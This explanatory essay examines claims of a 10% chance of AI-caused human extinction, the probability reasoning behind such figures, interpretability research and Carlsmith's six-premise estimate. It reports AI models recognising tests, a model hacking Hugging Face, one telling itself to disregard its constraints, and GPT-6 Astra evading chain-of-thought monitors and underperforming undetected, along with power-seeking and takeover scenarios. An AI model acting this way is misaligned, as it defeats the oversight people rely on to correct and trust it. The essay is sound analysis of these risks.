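# The probability of human extinction from advanced AI that we fail to understand, and its use as a reason to choose a research career

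## What does a "10% chance of human extinction from AI" claim?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will kill everyone or leave humanity with no say in its own future. Arguments about it go back to online forums of the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Part of the worry is that engineers create these systems by training them and cannot yet tell what goals a trained system is pursuing. Some people choose their careers based on this risk, and their reasoning starts from a probability, often around 10%.

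That number made headlines in September 2026 after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate was ">10% within the next decade". CBS News quoted the post in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what people intend, and a superintelligence is an AI that would outthink the most capable humans. Financial Express pointed out in *'AI could kill all humans'* that the figure is Hubinger's personal view and that Anthropic has not adopted it.

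The same week, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC programme Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, whether he too would put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, possibly within ten years. Hinton answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one, and that it would be very foolish to assume 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* Derbyshire then repeated his answer back to him without the ten years, and he said yes (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026).

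Retellings like this easily lose details. Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower bound, consistent with both 11% and 60%, yet several headlines reported it as 10%. His "could" is also ambiguous. Read literally, he might have been giving the chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, though nearly everybody took him to mean the chance that it will. Anyone comparing his figure with somebody else's needs to know which outcome each of them meant, by when, under what conditions and from what cause.

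### Credence and frequency

Hubinger's estimate is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 10% in a claim is about as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. By contrast, when an actuary puts a forty-year-old's chance of dying within the year at a fraction of a percent, that number is a frequency measured across a great many forty-year-olds.

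In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) objects to putting numbers on the risk. He points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one, so a lay reader who hears "10%" from an alignment lead will assume it rests on expertise that does not exist. Hinton concedes most of this. He told CNN in August that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). In October he told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He said you would not get in a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of overturning (reported in 凤凰网, 2026, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese account of the interview). The comparison makes his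 case look slightly stronger than it is, because people have data on how often cars overturn.

Hinton was answering Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had made Gold's complaint more bluntly in September: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). Huang is right that no experiment supports the 10%, but none supports a low number either, including his own estimate of zero for 2030. Companies and governments still have to decide whether to go ahead, and whoever decides without giving a number still acts as if the chance were large enough to matter or small enough to ignore.

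People assign credences to extinction from AI because they want to weigh choices. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of paying $50 and a 90% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of $5, so by this measure it is worth buying for $4 but not for $6.

A probability is therefore only one part of a risk estimate. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, proposes treating risk as a product, $R = H \times E \times V$. $H$ is the probability of the hazard, $E$ is the value of what is exposed to it, and $V$ is how vulnerable that thing is. For extinction, he notes that $E$ could include every human life from the catastrophe until the sun burns out. Two people who both estimate a 10% chance of extinction can disagree enormously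 about $E$.

### The outcome

Strictly, extinction means the death of every human, so a plague that spared a few million people in remote places would not count. Hubinger and Hinton both spoke of extinction in this sense, but most public estimates cover a wider range of outcomes.

*Disempowerment* is a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, with or without mass death. *Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, gives the example of a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. It distinguishes disempowerment and existential catastrophe from *catastrophic* risks, which affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, as Europe recovered after the Black Death killed a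 third of its people. The informal term *p(doom)* means the probability a person assigns to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Scribner found that some people who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent person's credences must satisfy

$$P(\text{extinction}) \le P(\text{existential catastrophe}).$$

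P(doom) covers extinction and other outcomes such as human disempowerment, so a person's p(doom) is at least as high as their probability of extinction, and it can be 10% even if they think extinction very unlikely. In the September discussion, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, but Christiano's phrase describes disempowerment, and he called the risk "meaningful" without putting a percentage on it.

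The outcome that Hinton's estimate refers to has also changed. In the Guardian interview, according to 凤凰网, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades. Weeks earlier, he had given the same range for "catastrophic harm", again as a gut feeling, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. It is hard to tell whether Hinton or the reporters changed the outcome.

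Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks used the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall asks what outcomes could be similarly bad. People usually answer with the definition of existential catastrophe, but that does not settle much, because they still have to agree on which losses are permanent and what humanity's potential was.

### The time limit

Suppose the risk were the same every year, at a rate $r$. The chance of getting through $n$ years is then $(1-r)^n$, and a 10% chance of extinction in ten years means

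$$(1-r)^{10} = 0.9, \qquad r = 1 - 0.9^{1/10} \approx 0.0105,$$

or about 1.05% a year. Keep that up for the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 and the total comes to $1 - 0.9^{7.4} \approx 0.54$. On this assumption, someone who says "10% in ten years" thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will have killed everyone by the end of the century.

Few forecasters assume that the yearly risk is constant. Hubinger said that present chatbots pose a low extinction risk and that he worries about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that build better AI systems (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). If he is right, the yearly risk is low now and will climb steeply as such systems arrive. It may well fall again afterwards. Hinton told the BBC that there are two possible futures, one in which people work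 out how to deal with the dangers in time and one in which they do not. In the good future, most of the risk is behind us. A person who thinks this way could consistently put the probability of extinction at 10% by 2036 and 12% by 2100, because the ten-year figure sets only a minimum for the longer one.

A 10% chance that AI ever causes human extinction is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance that it does so within ten years. At a constant rate, a 10% chance by 2100 means about a 1.4% chance in the coming decade. Someone who expects no superhuman AI before the 2070s could put the chance at 10% overall but almost zero for the coming decade.

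A person's estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years therefore depends on when they expect dangerous systems to arrive, even if their view of the danger doesn't change. Hinton said on Newsnight that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026). If someone had always put the chance that AI *ever* kills everyone at 10%, but their expected date had moved from the 2060s to the early 2030s, their ten-year estimate would have risen from almost nothing to almost 10%.

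The Los Angeles Times gave two different time limits for Hubinger's estimate. The body of its article correctly gave the limit as the next decade, but the summary at the top gave it as "this decade". It was Coxon, not Hubinger, who had spoken of the end of the decade. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance of extinction by the end of 2030, a little over four years away, requires a risk of about 2.4% a year, more than double the rate above.

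The quarrel between Hinton and Huang is partly an artefact of the same thing. Huang put the chance that 2030 would bring the end of the world at "0 per cent", in an interview that The Business Times reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there's '0% chance' that world will end* (2026). Hinton's 10–20% runs over decades. One could hold both views, near enough, by expecting the dangerous systems to arrive after 2030. (Huang also thinks that AI poses no extinction risk at all, so the two men do disagree. The 2030 figure is just a poor measure of how much.)

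### The conditions

Hubinger posted his figure without conditions, so it already includes his guesses about whether anyone will build a superintelligence by 2036, whether governments will step in, and whether safety research will catch up. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised him as giving 10% "without proper safeguards", which is a different claim. If Hubinger thinks good safeguards are at all likely, his figure for a world without them must be higher than his overall figure.

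Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the condition in the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To get from a conditional claim like this to an unconditional one, write $B$ for "someone builds superhuman AI within ten years" and $D$ for "it kills everyone within ten years". Since superhuman AI cannot kill anyone unless somebody builds it,

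$$P(D) = P(B) \times P(D \mid B),$$

where $P(D \mid B)$ is the probability of $D$ given that $B$ happens. Now take two imaginary people. One thinks superhuman AI has a 12% chance of arriving in time and a 95% chance of killing everyone if it does. The other thinks it 80% likely to arrive and 14% likely to kill everyone. The first gets 11.4% and the second 11.2%, and either could have written Hubinger's post. They would want very different things from a government, though, and a reader who knew only their headline numbers would take them for allies.

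Regulation is a slightly awkward condition for a forecast, because the person who gives the number often hopes to bring regulation about. A forecast that assumes the present course continues, with no new rules, can be a good warning and still turn out false because people heeded it.

### Estimates in the speakers' own words

Lists of p(doom) figures circulate widely. Grey and Segerie print one with twelve names, from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It puts Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, below 0.01% and Yudkowsky above 95%. They take the list from Wikipedia, the campaign group PauseAI and a survey paper, and they warn that many of the people on it gave no time limit and that they mean different things by "doom". The figures also differ between lists. Scribner gives Yampolskiy's as 99.99%, which leaves humanity a tenth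 of the chance of survival that 99.9% does. The usual figure for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is 10–25%, which Scribner describes as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" and IBTimes Australia as the chance of civilisational catastrophe. Neither quotes Amodei.

Far fewer estimates survive if one insists on the person's own words.

| Person | Date | Estimate, as worded | Outcome | Time limit and condition | Quoted by |
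|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | September 2026 | "0 per cent chance" | "the end of the world" | 2030 | The Business Times |
| Yann LeCun | quoted September 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom), not defined | none given | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" | death of all humans | a decade, from the question | NDTV |
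| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | ">10%" | death of all humans | "within the next decade"; no condition | CBS News |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Nate Soares | 2025 | "everyone dies" | death of all humans | no time limit; if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | IBTimes Australia |

The famous range runs from "below 0.01%" for LeCun to "above 95%" for Yudkowsky, but neither man's own statement gives a percentage. LeCun considers any such number a wild guess and instead compares the risk with that of nuclear war, which helps only readers who know how likely he thinks nuclear war is. In October he professed "zero concerns", according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Yudkowsky declines to give a percentage and makes a conditional claim instead. The two figures may fairly represent what the men believe, but someone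 else may have supplied them.

### The cause

None of these estimates is tied to a particular cause. Grey and Segerie sort the possible causes into three groups. In *misuse*, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by having it design a pathogen. In *misalignment*, an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Systemic* risks arise from the way AI spreads through society, without any single system or person being at fault. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, described something close to a systemic risk when he told the Los Angeles Times that people are handing more and more power to AI as it automates the economy.

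Hubinger's remark about recursive self-improvement and his complaint that nobody has a plan for alignment suggest that he worries mostly about misalignment. Hinton's worry is harder to classify. Asked how AI could cause human extinction, he told the BBC that it could cause chaos just by talking to people, design nasty viruses and carry out devastating cyberattacks, and that it had countless other ways to get rid of us "if it wanted to". The last phrase describes a misaligned system, but the viruses and cyberattacks could equally come from an AI doing what a person asked.

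For someone choosing what to work on, how the risk divides among causes matters more than whether the total is 8% or 12%. Suppose a person's 10% consists of four percentage points from human misuse and six from misaligned systems. Research into what trained systems are doing mainly addresses the misalignment risk, while better control over who can order synthetic DNA mainly addresses the misuse risk. Neither Hubinger nor Hinton gave such a breakdown.

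## How could failing to understand an AI system lead to extinction?

A company can train an AI model, test it for months and sell it to millions of people without finding out what goals, if any, the model is pursuing. Much of the worry about misaligned systems starts here, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train AI models instead of designing them line by line, so a model can end up with goals that nobody chose.
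2. Nobody can yet read those goals off the numbers that make up the model.
3. Tests show only how a model behaves under test.
4. A capable model with the wrong goals could behave well for as long as people were still able to correct it.
5. Its developers could therefore deploy it widely without knowing what they had, and find out when it was too late to stop it.

By then people have lost control of a powerful system, but nobody has died. Showing that every human would die as a result requires a further, harder argument.

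### Goals that nobody chose

Ordinary software does what somebody wrote it to do. If a delivery app lets you tip the driver, a programmer added that feature. The developers of a language model choose a general design, a huge body of text and a training procedure. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), compares this to growing a plant. The gardener picks the species and puts up a trellis, but does not decide where each branch goes and would struggle to explain why it went there.

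The argument assumes that a trained model has something worth calling a goal, and that this goal can differ from the one its developers intended. The second assumption is easy to believe because training rewards outputs, and different goals can lead to the same outputs. A model whose goal is to be helpful and a model whose goal is to score well will both give good answers while someone is grading them, but they will behave differently later, in situations that training didn't cover.

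Nothing here requires the model to be conscious or to hate anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that extra resources and continued operation help with a great many tasks, so a system may pursue them as means to something else. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI need not seek power at all. (The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has split an argument of this kind into six premises.)

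### What a passed test is worth

Developers watch how their models behave, but Amodei considers this an unreliable way to detect deception, which matters most here, because a deceptive model would also deceive its examiners. He compares it to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. You may learn something from how they answer, but you wouldn't want to depend on it.

AI systems have also become harder to test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

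A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Say that a developer starts with a credence $m$ that a new model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes the test, and a misaligned one passes with probability $q$. After a pass, the developer's credence should be

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{mq}{mq + 1 - m}.$$

If $m$ is 10% and the test catches nine in ten misaligned models, so that $q = 0.1$, a pass lowers the credence to about 1.1%. If misaligned models detect the test and always pass, $q$ is 1 and the credence stays at 10%.

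A useless test leaves the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%, which is also a limit of the argument. Not knowing what is inside a model is a good reason to distrust reassurance, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. The starting estimate has to come from somewhere else, and Amodei admits that people mostly get it from vague theoretical arguments about what training tends to produce. Some people find these arguments compelling and others find them laughable, and he has sympathy for both groups.

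To pass every check, a misaligned model would need to have a goal that extends beyond its current task, recognise when people are checking it, and keep pretending to be aligned across many conversations. Models have made good progress at recognising checks. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies how models work internally, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that models know they are language models and know that somebody is probably monitoring their reasoning.

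Evidence of lasting hidden goals is weaker. When Amodei wrote his essay, researchers had got models to lie in experiments with somewhat artificial training, but they had no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real use. In 2026, OpenAI's technology, operating outside human supervision, hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, according to the AFP report in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* (2026). In September OpenAI disclosed more cases, including an unreleased model that instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints", according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. These incidents make it much harder to say that misaligned behaviour only happens in contrived experiments. They are still poor evidence of lasting hidden goals, because a system waiting until nobody could stop it would be unlikely to break into a website first.

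To cause a catastrophe, a deceptive system would also have to spread so far, and have so much access, that people could not switch it off. According to Scribner, Bengio and colleagues judged in February that today's systems could not cause such a loss of control. An AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

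Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers call this text the *chain of thought*, and they can read it themselves or have another model read it. It is an unusually easy way to get evidence about what a model is doing, and OpenAI says it has helped reduce misbehaviour. But according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, researchers including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described it in mid-2025 as valuable but "fragile".

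OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected on certain sabotage tasks.

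OpenAI cautions that most of these results come from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, and it found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but Astra could also have drawn fewer flags because monitors were less able to detect its misbehaviour.

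Astra uses a *looped* design, which passes information through the same layers of the network several times, so the model can do more of its work before it produces any words. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning at all.

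### Interpretability as the remedy

If a model's behaviour and written reasoning can both mislead, researchers can try to examine its internal computations. Interpretability research tries to explain the model's behaviour from these computations. Amodei wants it to become something like an MRI scan. Before release, a developer would scan a model for tendencies to deceive or seek power, use more training to correct any it found, and scan again. He thinks many of the risks people worry about would be much easier to deal with if models were less opaque.

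Researchers have had some success in working out what happens inside AI models. Early work on image-recognition models found single artificial neurons that respond to wheels, and others that respond to cars partly by detecting wheels underneath. Language models are harder to interpret because most of their neurons help to represent many unrelated concepts at once. This arrangement, called *superposition*, lets a model hold more concepts than it has neurons, but it makes the individual neurons nearly meaningless to someone studying them. A sparse autoencoder partly undoes the mixing by looking for combinations of neurons that correspond to a single concept, or *feature*. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, so 30 million would be about 3% of them at best.

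Researchers can also adjust the features they find. When Anthropic strengthened a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model started mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can sometimes trace the whole chain of features that leads to an answer. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

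In one exercise directly relevant to safety, a team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and asked several other teams to identify it. More than one team succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Unlike a developer about to release a new model, however, these teams knew there was a flaw to find.

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and AI progress. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both guesses are right, these systems could arrive at least three years before interpretability can reliably diagnose their problems. He wants to speed up the research, and Anthropic has set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

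Sienicki and Sienicki write the general form of this race as a gap,

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for what AI systems can do at time $t$ and $C_{\text{control}}$ for people's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, as they say themselves, and a widening gap could still leave an adequate margin. The formula is shorthand for a worry and cannot tell anyone when to stop.

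### Doubts within the field

Nanda, who helped found this line of research, argued in 2025 that it will not reliably detect deception. Wiblin interviewed him that year and reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

Tools for interpreting AI systems miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against. The tools can also find things that aren't there. A simple classifier can pick out favourable film reviews better than chance from the internal states of an untrained network with random weights. So a pattern inside a model that correlates with lying may have no part in producing the lies.

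Finding a mechanism for deceiving people gives a team definite evidence, but showing that a model has no such mechanism is even harder, because the team may have looked in the wrong place. Nobody knows whether explaining 90% of a model, or even 99.99%, would be enough. A very capable model might even learn to arrange its computations so that the tools misread them. This is presumably harder than faking answers, but a clean result from the tools goes into the same formula as any other passed test, and nobody knows the value of $q$ for it.

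Late in 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole models, after disappointing progress by both the team and others. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour people now care about, in which large models act over many steps in complicated environments. The team now picks a concrete problem, such as finding the hidden goal of a model that researchers have deliberately corrupted, and tries the simplest method first. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to deal with a Claude model's awareness that it was being evaluated. Pushing the model's internal state in a chosen direction worked better than more complex methods.

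By 2026, researchers could use interpretability to find many concepts inside a model, trace some short chains of reasoning and help diagnose flaws, but not to certify that a model had no flaws. Newer tools are far easier to use because they describe a model's internal states in ordinary sentences. But *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* warns that these tools can add information that was never in those states, and that they are as opaque as the models they describe. In one trial, a tool attached to the wrong layer missed a flaw that researchers had deliberately built in.

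Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he has become a convert to *probes*, simple classifiers that check a model's internal states for signs of one thing, and that safety will need a portfolio of methods. How much a portfolio helps depends on whether its methods miss the same problems. If two checks each miss 30% of misaligned models and their failures are unrelated, only 9% of misaligned models pass both. A developer who initially saw a 10% chance that a model was misaligned could then lower that estimate to about 1% after it passed. If both checks miss the same models, 30% still pass, and the estimate falls only to about 3%.

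Some others in the field are more optimistic than Nanda. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that fully understanding neural networks is still a viable goal, and points to progress in finding simpler circuits that match what the model does. A Stanford essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that people built these networks and can inspect every part of them, so understanding them should be easier than biology, and biologists have not given up. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is more pessimistic than Nanda, and argues that other methods would probably work better for anything you hope to do with interpretability, especially catching deceptive models.

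### Do people need to understand a system to use it safely?

On one view, partial understanding is normal and good institutions make up for it. Doctors gave patients general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing how they worked. Nobody can predict every interaction among the parts of an airliner, yet flying is very safe. In both cases people rely on trials, redundancy, inspection and the study of past failures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, told AFP that governments should license AI much as they license aviation and medicine.

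The comparison with drugs and aircraft is reassuring about most AI failures. It is less reassuring about a deceptive system, because such a system could behave better during tests, which a drug can't do. Engineers also learned much of what they know about aviation from crashes, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. This second difference matters less if many smaller failures would come before a fatal one. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that people will get at least some warnings, and OpenAI responded to the summer's events by halting training of its latest models for two weeks.

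Some routes to catastrophe would also remain even if we understood AI systems. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, someone who uses AI to help make a weapon may be using a system that works exactly as its developers intended. Russell thinks misuse is the greater risk for the next year or two. Amodei replies that misuse is partly a problem of understanding too, because developers can find the tricks that get around a model's safeguards only by trial and error. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model has and how people get at it, they might block all such tricks at once. That would help a company protect its own model, but it would do little to stop someone who has a copy from removing the safeguards.

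The argument also assumes that developers would not release a model they knew was dangerous. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted the September debate, said that the companies understand the stakes well and are racing anyway. This year Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would continue anyway. A scan that clearly showed a model was dangerous would make such a decision harder to defend, but might not change it.

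Interpretability research could even make matters worse. Learning why a model fails at a task can help researchers make it succeed, and many more people work on improving AI than on making it safe. Amodei says that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, and invites competitors who dislike this to invest in it too. If the research advances capability more than control, it will widen the gap between the two, which it was meant to narrow. Researchers can reduce this danger by working on specific safety problems, such as detecting deception, where the findings are less useful for building a stronger model. However, they can't easily predict which findings those will be.

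### From losing control to the death of everyone

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even if a misaligned system had spread widely and nobody could shut it down, extinction would still need its own explanation. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some would adapt to almost anything. The explanation has to cover how the harm spreads, why nobody stops it, and why no group of survivors recovers, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Sienicki and Sienicki do not give a probability.

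Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research institute, led a 2025 study of how AI could kill everyone in practice, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to refute it by asking how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

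The RAND team expected that some people would survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. The CNN report describes nuclear weapons as "generally understood" to be capable of killing off all human life, but it gives no analysis to support this. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable. Much stronger greenhouse gases might make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get them produced on an industrial scale without inspectors noticing.

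The team found disease to be a plausible threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought engineered pathogens could kill an even larger share. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

Vermeer concludes that causing human extinction would be immensely hard but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help it, hide its actions, and keep running after the people who maintained it were gone.

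Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, thinks people underestimate how hard even the biology is. He told CNN that making a pathogen is like building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole model. If it were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. He also pointed out that descriptions of chemical weapons have long been public, but the weapons are rare because governments police the materials.

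Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers all this irrelevant. He worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and develop technology beyond anything people have, rather than one that takes over existing weapons. Russell similarly replies that chimpanzees could not give a good list of the ways humans might wipe them out. Xing calls this sort of appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving". He says it is good enough for a debate, but laws need a chain of physical evidence.

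Russell's comparison shows that our failure to think of a method proves little. But it is persuasive partly because we already know that humans have the means to wipe out chimpanzees. The dispute is over whether any means exist for killing 8.3 billion people before they can respond, and even a very intelligent system needs materials, energy and time for experiments. Xing's obstacles also have a weakness, since they depend on people to maintain them. Supply-chain controls, for example, work only while officials run them and notice what is going on.

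Soares more directly disputes RAND's requirement that the AI aim at extinction, because he thinks indifference is enough. An AI that has no concern for people, and almost any goal that more computers would help it achieve, might make the planet uninhabitable for humans. Humans have driven many species extinct in this way, by taking their land for farms without intending to exterminate them.

For that, the AI would need to run power stations and factories, with robots that can build more robots. Soares sees such robots as a possible point of no return, and they would also meet RAND's requirement that the AI carry on without human support. So the two accounts, though they seem far apart, have the same bottleneck. Until an AI can keep its own power on, it has a practical reason to leave people alive, whatever its goals are.

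This affects estimates of when extinction might happen. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his schedule for selling humanoid robots, according to Scripps News, and he is even further from having them build one another. A superintelligence might well achieve this faster. But someone could accept most of what Soares says and still think extinction is much less likely by 2036 than eventually.

The physical difficulty of killing everyone offers much less protection against disempowerment than against extinction. If a system that nobody can switch off controls the world's energy, money and weapons, scattered survivors like those RAND describes could not take back control. A person convinced by Vermeer and Xing should therefore lower their probability of extinction substantially, but lower their p(doom), which includes disempowerment, by less. Sienicki and Sienicki would hold disempowerment to the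 same standard of proof, however. People who hand decisions to machines lose control permanently only if they can no longer take those decisions back, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why they couldn't.

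## How is the argument for extinction turned into a number?

Nobody can count how often AI has taken control from humanity, so people who want a probability for it usually split the story into steps. They estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, then multiply:

$$P(A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1}).$$

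Say you have an 80% chance of catching a train and, if you catch it, a 90% chance of making the ferry it connects with. You will certainly miss the ferry if you miss the train, so your overall chance of making the ferry is 80% times 90%, or 72%. Multiplying 80% by this overall chance, instead of by the 90%, would count the risk of missing the train twice and give 58%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

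Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied this method to one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on such risks. It concerns what he calls *APS systems*, which beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make plans, carry them out, and understand reasonably well what they could do with power over people.

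| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
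| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases the first credence on his own forecast of AI progress and his colleagues' research. He doesn't argue for it in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own number. A reader in 2026 who thinks APS systems are nearly certain by 2070 might choose 95%, which raises the overall probability to 7.5%. He gives the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many jobs. Most of the other 20% reflects the possibility that collections of narrow systems might do those jobs just as well.

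He finds the third premise much harder to judge. He thinks it would be very difficult to make a system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters, and they can also limit its abilities and monitor what it does. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless the system is actively deceiving people, which would require a fairly specific set of incentives.

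A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller accidents before anything on that scale, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to respond. But he also thinks less careful developers would deploy risky systems anyway and put pressure on the rest. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because damage on that scale is much less severe than the loss of all human control, although a world that had already let the first four things happen would probably struggle to stop the fifth. He says he has not thought much about the sixth premise, which someone could reject if they expected the AI systems to make a good future without us.

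The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%, in a note that gives no new credences for the separate premises. Modest changes to the premises could account for the increase, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the total to 12%. Subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high values give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

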